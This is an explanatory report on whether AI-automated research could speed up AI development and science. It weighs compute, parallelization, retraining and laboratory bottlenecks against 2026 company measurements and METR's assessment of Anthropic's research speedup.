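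The blogger Snewman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speedups require almost every part of AI research to get faster. Besides running experiments, researchers collect and clean data, design tests and manage training runs. If ten of 200 activities did not speed up and together accounted for 1% of the work, progress could be at most 100 times as fast. The forecasters had argued that choosing experiments better could make up for slow steps, but Snewman doubted that it could make up for all of them.

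Greenblatt replied that the forecast's definitions rule out this problem. Its "superhuman AI researcher" can do the best human researcher's whole job faster, so no part of it remains at human speed. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, confirmed that the definition covers everything researchers and engineers at AI companies do to improve AI, though the forecasters treat data collection separately.

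Snewman accepted this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But an AI that can do every part of the job is harder to build than one that can do most of it, so Snewman now thought the milestones themselves might take longer to reach. Snewman was also still unconvinced that speedups in the hundreds were possible with a nearly fixed supply of computing power, real-world data and human experts.

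Greenblatt's reply shows that all labor would speed up, but AI agents would still have to wait for experiments and training runs. At 250x, 95 years of research would take less than five months, and at 2,000x it would take 17 days. That leaves time for one three-month training run at 250x and none at 2,000x. The forecast therefore requires much shorter runs or large improvements without new runs.

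Greenblatt agreed that compute could be a serious limit and thought the forecast's speedups were too high, but suggested that much better research taste and flawless implementation could make a given amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. That figure is extrapolated from a guess that the best employees of an AI company use compute about ten times as well as the median one. For comparison, the best expert in TasteVal needed 2.3 times as much GPU time as the best model.

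AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) includes experiment compute, whereas the group's original timeline forecast counted only labor. This change alone delayed the predicted arrival of superhuman coding by about a year, and all the changes together delayed it by three to five years. The new model also predicts slower progress after that point, mainly because it assumes that AI's research taste improves more slowly.

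In the new model, automating more coding helps less and less once experiments are waiting for computing power, and the fastest scenarios usually depend on research taste. Better AI has better taste, which helps it build still better AI, but good new ideas also become harder to find. With Lifland's median settings, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the improvement in taste, so if only taste improved, each doubling of the speedup would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster instead.

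Taking into account factors outside the model, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of fully automated coding, and a 60% chance within three years. His estimates were higher than the model's, partly because companies with abundant AI labor could switch to research that needs less computing power.

### How many researchers can work at once?

Even with plenty of computing power, a company may not be able to use all its AI researchers at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers can double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

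Trammell, who leads economic research at Epoch AI, uses "parallelization technology" for whatever allows people or agents to divide research, do it at the same time and combine the results. Examples are a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once and software that coordinates teams of agents. The useful amount of research is then:

effective research = the smaller of (research inputs) and (the amount that parallelization technology can handle)

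Standard growth models leave out the second quantity. They allow for some duplicated work but still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

What happens after AI automates research depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps up with growth in the number of AI researchers, the standard prediction of an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly, but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, progress may become permanently faster without continuing to accelerate.

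Suppose the number of AI researchers doubles every month, while the number who can usefully work together doubles every six months. If the two numbers start equal, after a year there are 4,096 times as many researchers, but only four times as many can contribute.

Trammell distinguishes two obstacles. Experiments contain steps that must happen in order, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten each one. AI researchers must also avoid repeating each other's work. They may be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records, but copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from switching to AI researchers, after which improving coordination becomes a separate research problem.

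Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones mostly duplicate work, and how far better coordination tools raise that number. The 12-hour tests in which a team of 100 agents did worse than a team of 64 are a small example of such an experiment, but they don't show how the limit changes as the tools improve. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

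### Retraining

If each AI improves the next, the time each round of improvement takes matters as much as the gain from it. Ord (2026) calls this time the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In an example Ord takes from computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, each doubling of computing speed makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into four years (2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4).

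This works only if the generation time keeps shrinking toward zero. If each pass takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 passes a year, however fast the researchers think. Capabilities could still grow faster than exponentially, because each pass could bring a larger gain than the last, but they could not reach infinity by a particular date. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

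In Forethought's note on retraining, Davidson estimates how much training runs would slow the loop. Suppose software efficiency must double five times before software progress is twice as fast. To make the whole loop twice as fast, the company must also halve the training time, which it can do by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model in half the time. Acceleration then takes six doublings instead of five, or about 20% longer.

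That calculation assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up. Davidson also modeled a sudden change, in which AI takes over research while a run still takes 100 days and algorithms double in efficiency about every month. Under one set of assumptions, capabilities in the model became infinite after 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it, or 10 months if the first run took 30 days instead of 100. Davidson expects some other limit to apply long before capabilities become infinite, so these times are useful mainly for comparison.

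The version with shorter runs seems more realistic. By Epoch AI's reasoning, when algorithms double in efficiency every month, a run longer than about six weeks isn't worthwhile, because a company that started later would overtake it. But a company can shorten a run only as far as it can spread the computation across more chips or use less computation. If training can't be split across chips well enough, retraining could slow progress much more than Forethought estimates.

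Some improvements don't require waiting for a new frontier training run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests improving the same model repeatedly through post-training, the shorter stage of training that follows the main run. A company can also make a model cheaper to run or give it better tools. It is unknown how much progress is possible before a new frontier run becomes necessary.

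### Learning from the real world

Some skills may require experience that no computer can speed up. One researcher Forethought interviewed pointed out that a lack of real-world data severely limits robotics, and that AI for controlling fusion reactors must also be tested in the real world. The researcher thought companies might do best to use their abundant AI labor to build laboratories that give faster physical feedback.

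Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts real work with simulated environments, where an AI can make billions of attempts. Google DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours of training. If a sales campaign takes a month to produce a result, an AI can make only 12 consecutive attempts a year. Running thousands of campaigns at once would provide more examples, but there would still be only 12 rounds a year.

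Forethought investigated several such objections, including that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It remained skeptical that these obstacles would stop progress from accelerating. In the discussion of *AI 2027*, Lifland similarly argued that an AI able to learn from very few examples would quickly pick up whatever a new field required. Transformer expects that such efficient learning will probably need a new approach.

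This objection is a stronger reason to doubt that AI will surpass people at everything than to doubt that it will speed up AI research. A company could automate work on algorithms first and use the results to make its models learn from fewer examples. Its models might then become very good at AI research well before they were good at work with slow feedback.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

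Much of the disagreement about computing power is over whether researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability. Davidson assumes they can when replying that experiments will need less computing power as algorithms become more efficient. A skeptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, for example those that use at least 1% of a company's computing power. More efficient algorithms don't let a company run more of these, because the frontier moves too.

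Some techniques seem to work only at large scale. Forethought's interviewees mentioned training on human ratings, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2. A commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that any number of experiments on models like GPT-2 could have led to models that reason step by step.

Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that can be run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were the limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. Greenblatt suggests that a company could also aim for a smaller final model, so that more of its experiments would be close to full scale. Using a thousandth of the computing power would set the company back slightly more than four years of algorithmic progress at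 the usual pace, which it might soon recover if research became much faster.

The best-known attempt to measure the effect, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), produced opposite results depending on this assumption. It used data on how four AI companies divided their research spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, which suggests that they were replacing labor with compute. The estimated elasticity σ is 2.58, which implies no ceiling.

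But the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose because frontier models grew so quickly. If research needs these experiments, the companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that labor could not replace it. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the margin of error includes zero, where extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments. Even a σ of 0.72, near the top of that margin, would put the ceiling at about 6x with equal weights.

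Whitfill and Wu warn that the result depends on several simplifications, such as treating all labor as equally good. They also had to guess some of the data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls their findings inconclusive and says nobody knows whether research needs larger experiments as training runs grow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also considers the evidence mixed, but says that if experiments must grow in proportion, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion.

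AI companies could find out more directly whether experiments and training runs would hold back automated research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, and using AI labor to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

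Elapsed time depends heavily on whether short experiments can replace long training runs. If a one-week experiment can answer a question that now takes a three-month run, a company can complete about 50 rounds a year instead of four. If the question still requires the three-month run, faster agents will spend most of the year waiting.

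## How much faster has research become inside AI companies?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published measurements of their own research in 2026. Most of the figures measure activity, such as how long agents run or how much code they write. A few count experiments, and even fewer track how fast a company's models are improving. Only this last kind shows how much sooner the company reaches a given level of capability.

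### Agent activity

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour day, spread over many agents running at once, including those that other agents start. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against concluding that research became three times as fast. The figure measures running time, so it would rise if an agent took twice as long to do the same job.

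On November 18, OpenAI published a second report under the main title *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its main figures. In October, the average researcher's agents ran for a total of 5.7 workdays each day. On delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

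Researchers also changed what they delegated, so better agents may explain only part of the rise. Success depends heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models. If a team delegated only these two kinds of work and monitoring grew from a tenth of its tasks to half, its overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% with no improvement in the agents. Monitoring did grow at OpenAI between January and August, but researchers also delegated more high-level work, which may have pulled the rate down.

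When an agent has to wait for a person's help, a task can take much longer than the work itself. In the September report, OpenAI found that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. If an agent gets stuck at six in the evening on a task that needs four hours of work, and nobody answers until nine the next morning, the task takes 19 hours.

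Agents also remove some waits. OpenAI's staff report that agents are especially good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels. Researchers who used to wait for the next session can presumably now get an answer in minutes, though attendance figures don't show how much time this saves. Using agents to monitor experiments may also reduce waiting, since an agent that restarts a crashed run at night keeps the GPUs from sitting idle until morning.

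Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much research work AI does, weighting each task by the time it would take a person. According to The Rundown AI, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely alone.

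If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup in labor to 1.35x. A larger speedup would have to come from the tasks that people and Claude share. The index also depends on Claude's judgment of its own contribution. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how people and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude evaluator rate the degree of automation.

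### More code and more experiments

The most striking figures are for code, such as the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. At Google DeepMind, AI writes most of the production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

People disagree about how much this speeds up engineering. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because people would use it to generate a lot of code with little value. A reader objected that developers at good companies check what they merge, so this would require the quality of merged code to have fallen a great deal. Both could be partly right, since code can work well and still be of little use.

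The number of experiments researchers run is a somewhat more direct measure of research progress. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But the company's computing power also grew significantly, and with twice the GPUs, researchers can run twice as many experiments at once without any of them finishing sooner. Researchers may also be running smaller experiments, which would raise the count without adding as much knowledge.

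Even if each of the extra experiments is as useful as the old ones, the next model need not arrive earlier. Suppose an idea for training a better model passes through the following stages, with invented but plausible durations in days:

| Stage | People only | Fast agents | Fast agents, longer queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Waiting for GPUs | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Running the experiment | 10 | 10 | 10 |
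| Analyzing the results | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Waiting for the next large training run | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 82 | 76.6 | 82.6 |

Agents ten times as fast as people cut the labor per experiment from six days to 0.6, so a researcher could prepare ten times as many experiments. Yet each idea reaches the training run only 1.07x as fast. If the extra experiments also double the wait for GPUs, ideas take slightly longer than they did before the company had agents. The next model may still be better, because more ideas are ready when its training run begins, but it doesn't arrive any sooner.

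### Finding the waits

OpenAI describes research as a chain of steps in which a failure at any one can hold up the rest. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Computing power already limits progress, and OpenAI thinks it may matter more as other limits ease. Measuring how long the work takes could show whether these shifts are happening, which counting code and experiments cannot do.

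One useful measure is the cycle time of an experiment, from the decision to run it to a result that someone can act on. Fast agents shorten this cycle, which covers the first four rows of the table, from 22 days to 16.6, a speedup of 1.33x. If an idea needs five rounds of experiments before it is ready, the agents would save 27 days instead of 5.4.

Companies could also report how long experiments wait for computing power. This should be easy to measure, because cluster software commonly records when a researcher submits a job and when the job starts and ends. Waiting times would also reveal a case in which the experiment count is misleading. Suppose a cluster is in use 60% of the time and an average job needs ten hours. In the simple queue described earlier, results arrive 25 hours after submission. If agents submit 50% more jobs, the cluster is in use 90% of the time and results take 100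 hours. The company completes 50% more experiments but waits four times as long for each result. A real cluster runs many jobs at once and can put urgent ones first, so the delay would still grow, but usually by less.

The time from an idea to its use in a finished model would be the most informative of these measures and the hardest to collect, because someone has to decide when an idea began and most ideas never reach a model. Averaging only the successful ideas would also make research look faster than it is in the first months after agents arrive, since only the fastest new ideas will have reached a model by then. A company could avoid this bias by following every idea from a given month and reporting how many it had adopted after three, six and twelve months.

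Together these durations would show which steps take the most time. If experiments finish sooner but ideas still take as long to reach a model, the delay comes from the training schedule, human decisions, or safety checks and deliberate pauses. If time spent in the queue grows as fast as coding time shrinks, the company needs either more GPUs or a smaller number of better-chosen experiments.

### How fast the models are improving

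The most direct evidence on capability comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score of Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). A gain that used to take a year now takes a little over six months. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, which would mean the same gain takes between about four and eleven months. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was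 1.4.

AI is probably responsible for much of the acceleration but not all of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the speedup from AI alone is about 1.7x.

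Anthropic's own estimate was similar, but its public wording gave a different impression. The company wrote in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

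A survey at OpenAI is weaker evidence for a speedup of the same order. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up to have frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If output were proportional to headcount, six people with agents would produce as much as ten without, so each would be about 1.7 times as productive. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave several reasons to distrust such surveys, including small samples, the framing of the questions and people's difficulty judging their own speedup.

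By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on its model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the work. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt. The model scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

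Weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). His remark is hard to reconcile with the safety report, but both could be right. If good ideas are getting harder to find, AI may have kept the index rising at its old rate when it would otherwise have slowed. Kavukcuoglu may also have had more recent models in mind. We can't check his claim from an interview, so the October measurement deserves more weight for the period it covers.

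### What the same data can support

Observers disagreed about what AI use in research means before these figures appeared. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how some saw the growing use of AI at leading companies as a sign that fully automated research was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

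In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a confident reading of METR's assessment, in which research is already about twice as fast, several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from accelerating further. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear. Agents may be starting to supply ideas as well as labor. OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

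A skeptic can point out that activity has grown far more than capability, and that Google's index has not sped up. OpenAI's interviewees still criticized the agents' research judgment. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, for which it is easiest to build benchmarks and train models, so progress on open-ended work could be slower. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

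The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is fairly strong, since even the lowest of METR's figures is above 1, but the evidence on how far it can go is much weaker. Suppose the whole 1.9x speedup came from faster labor, with waits unchanged. If labor became eight times as fast, in line with the growth in merged code, Amdahl's law implies that it used to take up about 54% of elapsed time, and even instant labor would bring the total speedup to only 2.2x. If labor became 2.5 times as fast, which is Kwa's estimate of the gain in researchers' productivity, it used to take up about 79%, and instant labor would bring the total to 4.8x. Anthropic would already have most of the speedup that faster labor can bring under the first assumption, but most of it would still be to come under the second.

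## How far can laboratory experiments be sped up?

An AI company can shorten many of its experiments by buying more GPUs. A biologist with more equipment can run more experiments at once, but cells and animals still grow at their usual speed. In *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*, Shi, Korshunova and colleagues (2026) studied mouse brains by switching off 1,947 genes linked to human disease and measuring how the brain cells responded. They describe the experiment in enough detail to show how the time was spent.

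### One experiment, step by step

The team first chose the genes. For each gene, they designed four guide RNAs, short molecules that direct a gene-cutting protein to that gene. A supplier made the matching DNA, and the team built it into a virus that can enter brain cells. They grew the virus in cultured cells and collected it after 72 and 120 hours. They injected it into 74 mice that were 16 days old and removed the brains three to four weeks later. Preparing the cell nuclei for measurement included two overnight steps. The team then read the RNA in 7.7 million nuclei to see which genes were active.

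The table's times for growing the virus, the wait after the injection and the overnight steps come from the preprint. Mouse pregnancy takes about three weeks, and the mice need 16 days to grow. The other durations are assumptions.

| Step | Days | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing genes and designing guides | 14 | Agents |
| Ordering DNA | 14 | A faster supplier |
| Building and checking the virus's DNA | 7 | Robots, in part |
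| Growing the virus | 5 | Neither agents nor robots |
| Breeding and raising mice, alongside the steps above | 37 | Neither, but a laboratory can keep mice in stock |
| Waiting after the injection | 25 | Neither |
| Preparing the brains | 14 | Robots, except for two nights |
| Sequencing the RNA | 7 | More machines |
| Analyzing the data and reading the literature | 90 | Agents |

The project takes 176 days. The mice add no time because they grow up during the 40 days of preparing the virus. If agents did the design and the analysis in no time, the virus would be ready after 26 days, but the project would have to wait for the mice. It would then take 83 days, a speedup of 2.1x. With mice of the right age in stock, it would take 72 days. If the laboratory had to breed its mice but robots and extra machines cut preparation and sequencing to the two nights, it would take 64 days, a speedup of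 2.75x.

These figures depend heavily on how long the analysis would take people. Instant agents would bring a speedup of only 1.4x if people needed 30 days instead of 90, and 5.4x if they needed a year.

The experiment's design saved far more time than any agent could. Each mouse received a mixture of viruses aimed at all the genes, and most of the affected nuclei carried a readable label showing which gene had been targeted. Testing the genes one at a time, with a three-week wait for each, would have taken 112 years.

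### Thirty-two minutes of analysis

In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research had 1,946 agents analyze this data and connect it with the scientific literature. The agents finished in 32 minutes. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* raises the prospect of finding clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's in minutes instead of months.

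The researchers estimated that one person going through the genes and papers in sequence would need months to a year. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026), they assumed a reading time for each gene and paper rather than timing anyone. Dividing the work among agents made the reports more thorough. On the largest workload, the team of agents cited more than 700 sources, while a single agent cited 11. In 60 blind comparisons, experts preferred the team's interpretation 45 times and the single agent's ten times, with five ties. This is evidence that the reports were useful, but the experts could not tell from reading them whether the explanations were true.

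Testing the leads takes much longer. One lead concerns the gene Dctn1, which made genes for cholesterol production more active when it was switched off. The researchers suspect a connection with the loss of nerve cells in disease. A new test in mice bred for the purpose would take at least 58 days from mating to the removal of the brains, about 2,600 times as long as the agents' analysis. It might take much longer, because many diseases that kill nerve cells develop in old age and a mouse is not old until about 18 months. Shi and colleagues suggest that their mice, at about six weeks, may have been too young to show strong effects from genes linked to psychiatric disorders.

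Cultured cells allow a quicker first check. The team used them to test guides for 15 of its genes, and it took about three days to go from plating the cells to extracting their DNA. But a dish of one cell type cannot show what happens in a whole aging brain.

The agents removed one long step, the analysis, but still left the time needed to produce the data and test a lead. *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, cites PerturbAI as saying that the data took months to produce. If producing the data took six months, analysis by people would have taken another six, and testing a lead takes six more, then the agents shortened the path from first experiment to tested lead from 18 months to 12.

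### More ideas than experiments

Other scientists report a similar shift. In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech published *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 637 scientists. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years toward later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

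The sample probably overstates both figures. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. All the scientists worked in the United States or Britain. "Downstream" also covers more than the laboratory. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that nearly a quarter of respondents said physical experiments or data collection held them up, and closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

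The scientists estimated that AI saved them almost seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would make their labor about 1.2 times as fast. Among those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking what the AI produced. In mathematics or programming, checking means reading a proof or running code, but in a laboratory science it often means doing the experiment, so the check takes as long as the experiment does.

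A growing backlog doesn't necessarily delay discoveries, because a laboratory can test its most promising ideas first. Suppose it can test five ideas a month and has 30 waiting. If agents add another 30, an idea at the end of the list waits a year instead of six months, but the laboratory still gains whenever the new ideas include better ones. Codreanu and colleagues did not examine how good the untested hypotheses were. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which suggests that many of the extra ideas are modest.

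### Self-driving laboratories

Robots can work through some of this backlog. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which the software summarizes the results so far, picks the next experiment or batch, and translates it into instructions for the equipment. The machines then run it, and the software analyzes the data.

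The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, uses such a loop to search for new materials. Robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and scan the products with X-rays. The lab runs through the night. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) puts its pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher.

Two separate gains can make such a laboratory faster:

speedup = (experiments needed before / experiments needed now) × (time per experiment before / time per experiment now)

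The first ratio, known as the acceleration factor, measures the speedup from choosing experiments better, and it depends on the strategy the algorithm is compared with. Adesiji and colleagues found a median factor of six relative to a reference strategy, but published factors vary widely. A laboratory whose experts already choose experiments well would gain less.

The second ratio comes from running the machines for more hours. A laboratory that runs 168 hours a week instead of 40 can do at most 4.2 times as many experiments in a row. Combined with an acceleration factor of six, this gives a speedup of at most 25x. If experts already choose experiments so well that the factor is only 1.3 (an assumed value), the speedup is at most 5.5x. Longer operating hours help less with long experiments, since an ordinary laboratory would also leave a 20-hour furnace run going overnight.

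Working around the clock therefore accounts for only a small part of the A-Lab's 100x. Robots can't make a powder react faster at a given temperature, so much of the rest probably comes from handling many samples at once. This greatly speeds up screening hundreds of materials but helps much less when someone is waiting for a single sample.

Self-driving laboratories can run only some kinds of experiment. They have made chemicals and materials, improved catalysts and mixtures, and engineered proteins. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes how agents and laboratory robots together found proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation still works mostly for some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder with animals. The laboratories are also expensive.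 In the mouse experiment, robots could have handled most of the liquids and samples, but that work took only a small part of the 176 days.

Even the experiments that robots can do often need a person nearby. When a rack jams or a sample spills in the A-Lab, work stops and a graduate student, sometimes in bed, gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely. If a laboratory stops after every 48 hours of work and waits 12 hours for help, it loses a fifth of its time. *La Agente 'Optima* (2026) describes a system that halts and calls for a person if the same unexpected fault occurs twice in a row. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warn in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) that faults can cause spills or unintended robot movements. They want systems that detect more faults, recover from them and let people step in.

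Better algorithms for choosing experiments would not prevent most of these stops. According to *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), laboratories fail more often because the algorithm picks an experiment that can't be done than because it picks a slightly worse one. For example, a mixture separates, a gel sets too early or a dispenser clogs. Instruments also drift and chemicals age, so a model that was accurate last month can be inaccurate now.

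Faults that nobody notices may waste the most time. If a robot fails to dispense a liquid but records that it did, the bad result influences the choice of every later experiment. *AEGIS* (2026) describes software that watches for such errors. It cites the A-Lab, which made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted, as a reminder that a completed run is not necessarily a successful experiment. *Nature* later corrected the 2023 A-Lab paper, which had reported dozens of new materials made within days, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

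### Grants, approvals and mice

Most of the delay in a research project may come before and after the experiment. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman argues that institutions and biology set the pace of biomedical research, and that AI so far improves almost none of the slow steps. A grant, if awarded, takes 12 to 18 months from application to award. Approvals for animal work, dangerous microbes or protected genetic data can take many months, as can breeding mice with the right genes. Journal revisions can take years. Blekhman points out that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster saves less than 5% of the total.

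Suppose a project needs 15 months for a grant, three for approvals, nine for experiments, three for analysis and six for journal review. Instant analysis would cut the total from 36 months to 33, a speedup of 1.09x. Blekhman would like grants decided in four weeks and papers published in two weeks. Those changes, without any AI, would cut the total to about 16.5 months, a speedup of 2.2x.

These numbers, like Blekhman's 5%, are illustrations, and they include every delay in full, as if no other work could happen during it. A laboratory can apply for its next grant while the last one pays for the current work. Other scientists can often use results before a journal publishes them. Shi and colleagues posted their mouse data in a preprint in March, and the agents' analysis of it came out in October. If neither the grant nor the journal holds up the work, the project takes 15 months and instant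 analysis cuts it to 12, a speedup of 1.25x. Blekhman's argument is strongest for a new laboratory with no money yet, or for a study that needs its own approval.

Some institutional delays also include work that agents can do, such as drafting a grant proposal or an application to an ethics committee. A complete application may avoid a round of corrections, but agents can't make the committee meet sooner.

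Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco company that announced a laboratory that can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six modules designs drugs. The company built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speedup came from reorganizing the laboratory, not from the AI.

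The example also weakens the claim that biology limits how fast experiments can go, because Capable removed most of the waiting without changing any biology. The remaining wait depends on the question. A day may be enough to see whether a drug reaches a tumor in a mouse, but not whether the mouse lives longer.

### A century of biology in ten years?

Dario Amodei expects much larger gains than any of these calculations give. Blekhman quotes him as predicting that AI would compress the progress human biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years, a speedup of about 10x.

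Amodei's forecast comes from an essay that *翻译* reproduces in part, with a Chinese translation. In the essay, Amodei lists data, the speed of the physical world and the complexity of living things as the main obstacles to applying intelligence to biology. But Amodei argues that AI would do the whole job of a biologist, including inventing new methods, instead of only analyzing data. Much progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing and cheap DNA sequencing, that make many later experiments faster or possible for the first time. Amodei thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries far more often. Biologists had known about CRISPR, the bacterial defense system behind gene editing, for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool.

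The mouse experiment supports the idea that better methods can speed up research. It combined gene editing with single-cell sequencing to fit 1,947 tests into one wait of three to four weeks. If AI found methods like this ten times as often, biology could speed up a great deal even if mice grew no faster.

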